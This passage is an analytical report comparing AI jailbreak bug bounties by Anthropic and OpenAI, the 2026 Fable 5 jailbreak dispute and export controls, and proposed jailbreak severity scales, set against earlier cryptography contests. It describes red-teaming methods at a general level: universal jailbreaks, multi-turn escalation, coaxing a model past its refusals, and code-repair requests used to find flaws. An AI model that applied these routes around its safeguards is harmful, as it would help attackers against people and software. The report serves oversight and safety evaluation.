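Anthropic set itself one deadline. If it learned of a meaningful change that could materially weaken the report's argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". Anthropic, which employs the officer, would decide which changes were material and what action was appropriate. For individual jailbreaks, it aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks, depending on the threat. It described other possible steps, such as adding layers of defence or raising the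 bounty, as examples "rather than commitments". Neither of the May 2025 reports specifies a test result that would oblige Anthropic to withdraw the model or tell the public.

Anthropic justified keeping its options open by arguing that it could repair the classifiers quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty by date. Training a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

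If most repairs go this well, withdrawing a model whenever somebody finds a jailbreak would be an overreaction. But Anthropic could still have promised to suspend the model's help with biology if a repair failed or took longer than a stated number of days. It acknowledged that some attacks would need entirely new defences, which could take weeks or months, but made no firm promise about what would happen to the model in the meantime.

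At least one such case may have arisen. A bounty participant spent 100 hours finding a technique that got Claude Opus 4 to answer all eight questions, and outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for the system that replaced that model's classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't date these discoveries or mention an investigation by the Responsible Scaling Officer, so readers of the paper cannot check whether Anthropic considered the discoveries material or met its 30-day deadline.

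## OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025 and 2026

Two months after Anthropic's bounty on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI began paying outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in its own models. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on 17 July, covered ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with nearly the same rules. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, so its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for both.

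In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and limited testing to Codex Desktop, an app for the company's coding agent. Testing began on 28 April, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*, and was due to end on 27 July. Before it ended, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and announced that the bounty would become a continuing private programme.

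| Model | Failure condition | Prize | Who may enter | Testing | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | One prompt gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat | $25,000, or $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts | Invited specialists and approved applicants | From 29 July 2025 | Agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
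| GPT-5 | The same, without prompting moderation | The same | The same | From 16 September 2025 | The same |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt gets answers to five biology questions from a clean chat, without prompting moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | The same | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | The same |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | A universal jailbreak defeats OpenAI's "predefined biosafety challenge" | $50,000 | Approved applicants, at any time | From July 2026, with no end date | Agreement required, coverage not stated |

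OpenAI could also pay smaller awards for partial successes in every round.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 before bounty testing on them began, so no result could have delayed their release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, states that the bounty's purpose is to find out whether a reproducible universal jailbreak exists after deployment, so that the company can learn from it and respond quickly. The announcements do not commit OpenAI to suspending a model or telling the public if somebody wins.

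### One prompt, a clean chat

To win the full prize for GPT-5.5, a tester had to find one prompt that worked for all five questions from a clean chat, meaning one with no earlier messages.

Requiring a single reusable prompt has two advantages. OpenAI's staff can test it by using the same text with each question, so they don't have to decide whether several prompts are variations of one method, as Anthropic had to after its public demonstration. Such a prompt is also the easiest kind of jailbreak to pass on, because the next user needs no skill.

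The condition is less clear about what counts as an answer. The published rules omit the questions, the level of detail an answer needs and the name of any judge, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI avoided the grading problems of Anthropic's first bounty.

The change from ten questions to five may have made the prize much easier to win. For example, a prompt with an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. The new questions may be harder, though, and the rules do not state how many tries a tester gets.

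Several harmful outcomes would not meet the condition. A prompt that got nine of the ten answers in 2025 would have fallen short, although the model was supposed to withhold all of them. Five separate jailbreaks, one for each question in the GPT-5.5 bounty, would give a criminal all five answers, but a tester who found them would also have had to rely on OpenAI's discretion for an award, because the company had dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts.

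In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it worries less about isolated failures because, like Anthropic, it expects a weapon builder to need repeated help. Frequent refusals and account bans would therefore slow the builder down. This reasoning supports paying most for a jailbreak that works widely, but it is a weaker reason to insist on a single prompt, because a small collection of reliable prompts could serve the same purpose.

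The clean-chat rule also seems to exclude attacks that depend on a long conversation, in which the attacker starts with harmless questions and adjusts to the model's replies. OpenAI considers such attacks realistic enough to use in its own jailbreak tests, where the attacker can "probe, adapt, and escalate over the course of a conversation".

The requirement not to trigger moderation, which OpenAI added in the GPT-5 round, is harder to assess. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier passes conversations about biology to a slower model, which can block an answer. OpenAI may also review or ban accounts that repeatedly cause concern. If "moderation" means a block, the rule is reasonable, since an attacker who gets no answer has gained nothing. If it includes a warning that leads to a later review, an attacker could read all the answers before anyone acted, and the jailbreak still would not win the bounty.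 The public rules do not specify which meaning applies.

Some attacks are out of scope. For example, a prompt that worked on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT but not in Codex Desktop would not have won. The 2026 rounds also replaced "bio/chem" questions with biology questions, although OpenAI still rates its models as High in both fields. It prioritizes biology in its capability tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

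The scope of the continuing programme is vaguer, because OpenAI did not specify in the July announcement which versions of GPT-5.6 are eligible. All three versions are rated High in biology, but the cheapest, Luna, lacks the new classifiers that monitor the internal activity of the other two as they generate text. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so the public may never learn exactly which models the bounty covers.

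### An unreported result

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card seven months after testing on GPT-5 began, but the card's bounty entry gives no results from the 2025 rounds. The July 2026 announcement doesn't mention any either. The GPT-5.6 card describes OpenAI's safeguard testing at length but reports no bounty results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out five weeks after the GPT-5.5 round closed, but its biology and safeguards sections don't mention the bounty.

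These documents don't show how many people took part, how long they worked, how many jailbreaks they reported or how much OpenAI paid. Telegram, by contrast, announced that nobody had won its contest.

The July reward increase is weak evidence that nobody had yet won the full prize for GPT-5.5. Under the April rules, only the first universal jailbreak would earn the full $25,000. On 9 July, with 18 days of testing left, OpenAI raised the reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which would have made little sense if somebody had already won the GPT-5.5 prize. But the July announcement does not mention a requirement to be first, and OpenAI may have decided to pay for more than one jailbreak.

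Little can be concluded from the size of the prize either. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, $50,000 pays for 400 hours of work, several times what participants reported spending on universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's systems. That looks generous to a tester who expects to succeed, but one who doesn't know how many others are competing, or whether a winning prompt exists at all, would value it much less.

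OpenAI's silence has several possible explanations, and the available evidence does not favour any of them strongly enough to rely on it. OpenAI's testers might have found something, since a company whose bounty had gone unclaimed would have good reason to say so publicly, as Anthropic did in January 2026. OpenAI might also keep all results private as a matter of policy, or too few people might have taken part for an unclaimed prize to be worth mentioning.

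Some of OpenAI's other published evidence about its biology safeguards suggests that the bounty mainly tested the classifiers. For the Astra card, OpenAI measured how often its models refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts without classifiers. On the most severe biology requests, GPT-5.5 refused 12.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. OpenAI had written the prompts with AI systems trained to attack its earlier models, which makes those models look weaker than they would be in ordinary use. Still, anyone able to produce such prompts could have got past GPT-5.5's own refusals most of the time.

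Experts who tested GPT-5.5 before its release had a similar experience. OpenAI reports that their sustained work made the model itself fail, but that a classifier identified the important jailbreaks and the final system blocked all the severe ones the company had verified. It does not say how many jailbreaks the experts found or how many hours they worked. Blocking known jailbreaks is also limited evidence that the system would block new ones, which the bounty was meant to find.

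Outside testers' results can look quite different from a developer's own. In OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. The two figures may both be right, because the tests used different material and SecureBio has noted that answers other than refusals vary in how risky they are. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would probably have thought the safeguards were stronger.

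### The nondisclosure agreement

Everyone accepted into the bounty must sign a nondisclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, it covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where a completion is a model's answer. The public rules give no end date for this obligation and make no exception for jailbreaks that OpenAI has fixed.

OpenAI has strong reasons to keep some of this secret, because publishing it could help attackers in a way that publishing the factors of RSA-129 could not. Anyone with an account could copy a working jailbreak and use it within minutes against a model already on the market. A fix may stop the original wording but not a variation, and the same method may work on another company's model. The answers are even more sensitive than the prompts, because they could help an attacker long after OpenAI has retired the model. Even the questions might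 show which steps specialists think are hardest for someone trying to make a weapon.

These reasons apply to prompts, answers and questions, but the agreement also covers "findings" and "communications". A tester's findings presumably include having worked for 60 hours without success. Communications would include an argument over whether OpenAI had graded an answer fairly, or a complaint that it took months to fix a jailbreak. Publishing any of these would give an attacker little help.

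Felten's team could avoid SDMI's secrecy clause by declining the prize money. OpenAI requires a secrecy agreement from every accepted applicant, so its testers do not have that choice.

Outsiders therefore cannot check whether anyone has won. If OpenAI announced that nobody had, a tester who disagreed would have to break the nondisclosure agreement to explain why. If somebody has won, customers do not know that the safeguards failed, and other developers cannot look for the same weakness in their models. The bounty may therefore improve the safeguards while adding almost nothing to the public evidence that they work.

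Secrecy may also put off good testers who want to publish their work. An unclaimed prize is less reassuring if the agreement kept away the people most likely to win it.

### What OpenAI could publish

For each round, OpenAI could release the following without describing a jailbreak or revealing a question:

- the number of people who applied, took part and submitted reports
- the total hours they spent attacking the model
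- the largest number of questions that any single prompt got through
- whether anybody met the failure condition and, if so, how many hours it took
- how long OpenAI needed to fix each successful jailbreak, and whether the fix held up when testers tried again

Anthropic published participant counts, estimated hours and the number of questions answered for several of its systems. OpenAI has released comparable figures for other tests. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and it succeeded on none after further work on the safeguards. The GPT-5.5 card reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards.

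The time to first success would be the most useful figure. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers "spend considerable time and effort to discover them", but "considerable" could mean 20 hours or 2,000. A biology bounty is a good way to measure that time, at least for the kind of people who enter it.

If nobody succeeds, the total hours matter more. Fifty specialists who each worked for 40 hours would provide much better evidence than five who each gave up after an afternoon. Because self-reported hours are unreliable, OpenAI could publish a range, along with the number of requests participants sent.

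Publishing these figures would carry some risk. News that a jailbreak exists might encourage others to look for it, so OpenAI should wait until it has a fix. A very short time to first success might attract attackers even after the fix. But it would mean that the safeguards had been weak, which is what customers and governments most need to know.

OpenAI could also let an outside organisation verify that it had not changed the test. Before a round starts, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the questions and grading rules. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. Including a long random number in the file would stop outsiders from using the hash to test guesses about its contents. An organisation that already handles sensitive biology, such as SecureBio, could later compare the file with the hash,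 regrade a sample of the reports and publish its conclusions without revealing any of the questions.

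## The Fable 5 dispute, June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided that the safeguards on a new Anthropic model were inadequate, even though Anthropic had been open about its bounties. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, and three days after the model's release the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was trivial. Neither side could show that the other was wrong, because they had never agreed on what would count as a failure.

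Anthropic had released the model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5, the public version, is the same model with extra classifiers. When these flag a request, such as one about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

The classifiers were restricting much greater ability than Opus 4.8 had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. With no safeguards, and with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

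### The launch claim

At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic said an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", according to ITPro. Outside organisations that Anthropic asked to attack the safeguards had not found one either.

Participants spent most of those hours attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan ran two contests with Anthropic. In the public one, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. Anthropic believed the attempts represented roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or 36 seconds each. The private contest, on Fable 5 itself, drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. At 36 seconds each, those submissions would total 20 hours, though they may well have taken longer.

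Anthropic disclosed all this in the system card, along with several other limits. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Identity checks and a short schedule also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. These details circulated less widely than the headline figure, and CyberScoop later described the 1,000 hours as testing of Fable 5.

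Other tests suggest the safeguards were a real improvement. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could work through a task in small pieces and start again after a block. It completed 73% of the test tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 or 4.7 could usually do, so that failures would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

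The system card also contains something close to a failure condition. Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. It did not define what the experts would have to achieve in that time.

### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic published its interim findings in the system card. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not get it to complete long tasks reliably, and were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

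Whether this contradicts the "several days" forecast depends on what the safeguards were supposed to withstand. They failed within a day against single questions but still mostly worked against long tasks after two or three days. Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks still held because Anthropic defined these as jailbreaks that unblock "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously" and cared most about long tasks.

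The institute cautioned that the time its testers needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models. The testing window was short, and the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The result is still better evidence than the bounty of what an expert could do, because the testers attacked the actual safeguards, combining manual and automated methods.

Other testers' results varied with the method. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 answered none of its harmful questions. The company Trajectory Labs tested Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. It adapted a method for an earlier version of the safeguards and used it to exploit a Firefox flaw. The adaptation took five days, consistent with the "several days" forecast, and the method did not work for other kinds of task.

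### A jailbreak claim on X

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's argument that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said Pliny had not disabled the separate classifiers and had only persuaded the model to keep talking after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all models. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

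If Anthropic described the answers correctly, they were not dangerous. But the company counts the model's own refusals among its defences, and Pliny seems to have got past those. Anthropic and Pliny had also not agreed on what would count as a true jailbreak. Anthropic announced its definition after seeing the claim and then applied it, and Pliny could not appeal to an independent judge.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

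*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the company's findings with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

Anthropic had sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She describes the paper in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to repair open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It did, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Kahn (2026) explains the security concern in *‘Fix this code’*. A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to look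 for weaknesses.

On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that this was a narrow bypass. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off an AI model already in public use.

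### Whether it was a failure

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He added that the administration had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return soon. The demand, as Sacks described it, did not specify how often a fix would have to work or whether it had to stop variations of the technique.

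The government released little about what had alarmed it. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Such use would have been a much stronger reason to act, but Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that officials had not raised the suspicion with the company.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few simple, already known flaws, and had confirmed that other public models could find them too. The company said it had never promised perfect resistance to jailbreaks and doubted that any developer could achieve it. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new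 one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that in one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had since given the same task to eight other models, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find all the flaws that Fable 5 had found.

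An administration official responded to this argument by telling Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level that Mythos had reached. On this view, a jailbreak is dangerous because of what the model behind the safeguards could do next, even if the first demonstration is unimpressive. That is a reasonable worry about a model that can write exploits as well as Mythos 5 can. But according to both Anthropic and Moussouris, Amazon had not shown that its technique could unlock any of those stronger abilities.

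Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the technique was a bypass. Defenders need models to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests for them, work she called "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She predicted that blocking the behaviour would make the model worse at this work.

Her review carries weight because she knows the field and seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper. But she read it at Anthropic's request, and some officials did not regard her as neutral. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that consulting her might have made matters worse. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is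 good evidence of how much defenders valued the model but adds little about what Amazon had found.

Much of the disagreement came from conflating two questions: whether somebody got the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, and whether an attacker would gain anything from it.

The answer to the first question is probably yes, at least once. After the dispute, Anthropic published a list of the hacking-related uses that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic lists repairing simple or already identified flaws as harmless, and developing exploits as a use to block. Most of what Amazon reported seems to fall under the harmless uses, but the one demonstration of an exploit seems to fall under those the classifiers should block.

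Anthropic has the better evidence on the second question, although it ran the comparison itself. But its argument about weaker models cannot settle the first question. Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers to block hacking, could usually do each task in Anthropic's own bounty. If a contestant had found one technique that completed every task, Anthropic would have had to call it a universal jailbreak, even though customers could already get the same work from an older model.

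### The return on 1 July

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

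This figure covers one known technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or say whether they included variations an attacker might try next. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which were in place when the government acted. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

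Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same result from Opus, unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request. The new classifier makes more sense as protection in case the technique also works on harder targets, where Fable 5 is much better than Opus.

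Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was the harm she had predicted, because routine coding and debugging is defenders' daily work. She was apparently right about that harm, though she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique. Outsiders cannot tell how large the harm is without false positive rates from before and after the change.

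Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, notes that Anthropic now also lets researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Even if Amazon had reported its finding through such a programme, Anthropic would still have needed a way to convince the government that it had judged the finding correctly.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 came back. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reports that OpenAI had limited the model to a small group of vetted partners since 26 June at the US government's request, and that the government cleared a wider release on 8 July.

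The same newsletter quotes the model's system card on the UK institute's findings from privileged access before the release. The institute's testers had developed universal jailbreaks for hacking, "often" within hours, and some of these let the model complete long tasks that involved finding flaws and writing exploits. They had not managed this with Fable 5 by its launch.

| Model | What the UK institute's testers achieved | Time | What happened to the model |
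|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak for hacking | Six hours | OpenAI released it in April |
| Fable 5 | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks | A few hours, then about two days | Anthropic released it on 9 June and switched it off from 12 June to 1 July over Amazon's report |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking, some of which worked on long tasks | Often within hours | OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July with the government's approval |

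The times are not strictly comparable, for the reasons the institute gave about Fable 5. But the testers' results differed greatly, and the government was stricter with the model that had held up better. No rule based only on how widely a jailbreak works, or how long a task it can complete, would have taken Fable 5 offline and allowed GPT-5.6.

A rule that also considered the underlying model might have treated the two releases differently. The government regarded Mythos as more dangerous than anything else on the market, so it could consistently have demanded stronger safeguards for it. Officials also had two weeks to examine GPT-5.6 while few people could use it, but they learned of Amazon's report when Fable 5 was already public. The difference in treatment would also be less striking if OpenAI fixed the institute's jailbreaks before the launch.

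Critics suspected a political motive. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner doubting that "objective national security concerns" explained the controls. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. The government published no standard before it acted, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same standard to both companies.

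### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, as CVSS does for software vulnerabilities. After Fable 5's return, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

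To grade a jailbreak, an assessor goes through these steps:

1. Score the capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. If the score is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and the scoring stops.
2. Score the breadth, which is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
3. Score the ease of weaponization. This is high if someone who knows the technique needs little further effort or skill with AI models to mount an attack.
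4. Score the discoverability, which is high for a technique that is public or easy to find.
5. Add up the scores to get a provisional level.
6. Raise the level if the rubric seems to underestimate the danger. Nobody may lower it.

Reasons to raise the level include a single especially dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the developer cannot quickly stop.

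Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that many other programs use. If a jailbreak had led a model to this flaw in December 2021, when, in the example, no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbreak led a model to the same flaw today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner detects it. The capability gain and the level would both be zero, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

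This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but less suitable for judging a safeguard claim, because the level can fall without any improvement in the safeguards. If a rival releases a stronger model with weak protection, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will be rated less severe. A developer can even cause this with its own releases. To use the scale as a failure condition, a company would have to name the comparison models and tools, and the comparison date, before testing starts.

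Amazon's jailbreak shows how much depends on the first score, capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, that score was zero, which makes the jailbreak level 0 even though it was easy to use and newspapers had described it. If a government assessor scored the capability gain as 1, the other scores would count too, and at least two of them would probably be high. The two sides disagreed about the capability gain in June, so using the scale would have shown where they differed but not who was right. The rule against lowering a level also offers less protection than it seems to, because a company that wants a low level can give a low first score.

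### The alternative from CNAS

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed four axes for grading jailbreaks, writing for the US government. It did not propose adding up scores.

| What the axis grades | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks, which also covers how dangerous the material is |
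| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within a field or across several |
| How long a task it works for | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people could obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion, which also covers how many could reproduce it |

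The depth axis would have been useful in the summer of 2026. The UK institute's first jailbreak of Fable 5 worked for single questions, while its best jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked for long tasks the model carried out by itself. An assessor using Anthropic's scale could record this difference only indirectly, through the capability gain or the ease of weaponization.

Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks more simply into minor, narrow harmful and universal. Minor jailbreaks reach only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, or sometimes an ambiguous case. On 30 June, Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. The institute's result doesn't seem to fit that category, because Anthropic's own system card describes jailbreaks that sometimes enabled several steps of malicious activity.

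Neither scale commits anyone to a particular response. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary defences immediately against the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. However, it named no level at which it would withdraw a model. CNAS listed possible responses, from a patch to a complete shutdown, and recommended that the government match its response to the risk.

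CNAS was clearer about who should judge. It wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. If such a process had existed in June, the government could have checked for itself whether weaker models did the same as Fable 5.

Resilient Cyber objects to letting companies control the scale that grades their own models, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws, and the article's author discloses being one of its founding members. The article also warns against letting one number decide what to fix first, a mistake organisations made with CVSS. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, and neither Anthropic's axes nor those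 of CNAS include what the model is connected to.

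## How the cases compare on failure, price and trust

Anthropic and the US government could not settle their argument over Fable 5 because they had not agreed on a failure condition or a judge. The table compares that dispute with the other cases. The prize column lists the highest sum offered for a single result, and the effort column lists only what outsiders learned about the effort involved.

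| Case | Failure condition | Judge | Fixed and public target? | Top prize | Effort revealed | Disclosure rule | Consequence of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA factoring | Two primes that multiply to the number | Anyone | Yes | $200,000 | 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 | None | Users chose longer keys |
| DES | The key to a posted message | Anyone | Yes | $10,000 | $210,000 for a machine that averages about 4.5 days per key | None | Banks' standards committee sped up its move to triple DES |
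| FEAL-8 | The key, from four pages of known text | NTT, though anyone could test a key | Yes | About $7,000 | None | None known | NTT said in advance it would keep the cipher |
| SDMI | Watermark gone, music undamaged | Automated oracles, then SDMI's listeners | Fixed for three weeks, but secret | $10,000 | Three weeks at most | Winners give up the right to discuss findings | A legal threat to the winning team |
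| Telegram | A secret email address read from encrypted traffic | Telegram, with keys released after the second contest | Public protocol | $300,000 | None | Winner explains the attack to Telegram | Nobody won |
| Pwn2Own | Contestant's code runs on the device, or specified data leaks | Zero Day Initiative | Latest version on the day, on general sale | $1 million | Minutes on stage, not months of preparation | Maker learns at once, the public after a fix or 90 days | Maker has 90 days to fix the flaw |
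| Vendor bounties | A reproducible flaw within scope | The vendor | On general sale, but always changing | $2 million at Apple, before bonuses | Seldom published | Secret until the fix | Vendor repairs the flaw |
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | One jailbreak for ten questions | Language models, then Anthropic | Unreleased prototype | $15,000 | 4,720 hours without a win | Anthropic published totals | None promised |
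| Anthropic demonstration, 2025 | One jailbreak for eight questions | Claude, then Anthropic | Fixed for a week, open to all, inner workings secret | $20,000 | About 50 hours per winner | Anthropic's disclosure policy | None promised |
| Anthropic bounties, 2025–26 | One jailbreak for eight questions | Anthropic | Closed and changing | $35,000 | 27 hours per win on the first system, no full win on the last | Anthropic published totals months later | "Corrective action" within 30 days if Anthropic judges the change material |
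| OpenAI biology bounties | One prompt for five or ten questions | Not named | Closed, with secret questions | $50,000 | None | Nondisclosure agreement | None promised |
| Fable 5 dispute | Not agreed in advance | Anthropic and the government, separately | Closed | None | Hours to days, from the UK institute | Amazon's paper stayed private | Anthropic switched the model off for 19 days |

### How much judgement a verdict needs

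Some of these verdicts follow from arithmetic, and others depend on somebody's opinion. From least judgement to most, the order is roughly this:

1. Anyone can multiply two primes or try a DES key on a message. The sponsor's honesty doesn't matter.
2. A machine applies a fixed test, as with Apple's target flags and SDMI's watermark oracles. Entrants have to trust whoever runs the machine, and one of SDMI's oracles rejected correct answers.
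3. At Pwn2Own the audience can see that a contestant has taken over a printer. The judges' discretion mostly concerns whether the flaw was new, which changes the payment.
4. In a vendor bounty, company engineers decide how much an attacker could do with a flaw.
5. In the AI bounties, a grader reads an answer and decides whether it is detailed enough to be harmful. Somebody must then decide whether several prompts amount to one method.
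6. In the Fable 5 dispute, the two sides had to argue about the condition itself.

Most of the disputes arose at the step that needed judgement. The oracles confirmed that Felten's team had removed SDMI's watermarks, so the dispute was over whether the music still sounded good enough, which SDMI left to human listeners. Nobody disputed that four entrants in Anthropic's public demonstration had passed all eight levels, but Anthropic had to use judgement in classing one of them as borderline "universal".

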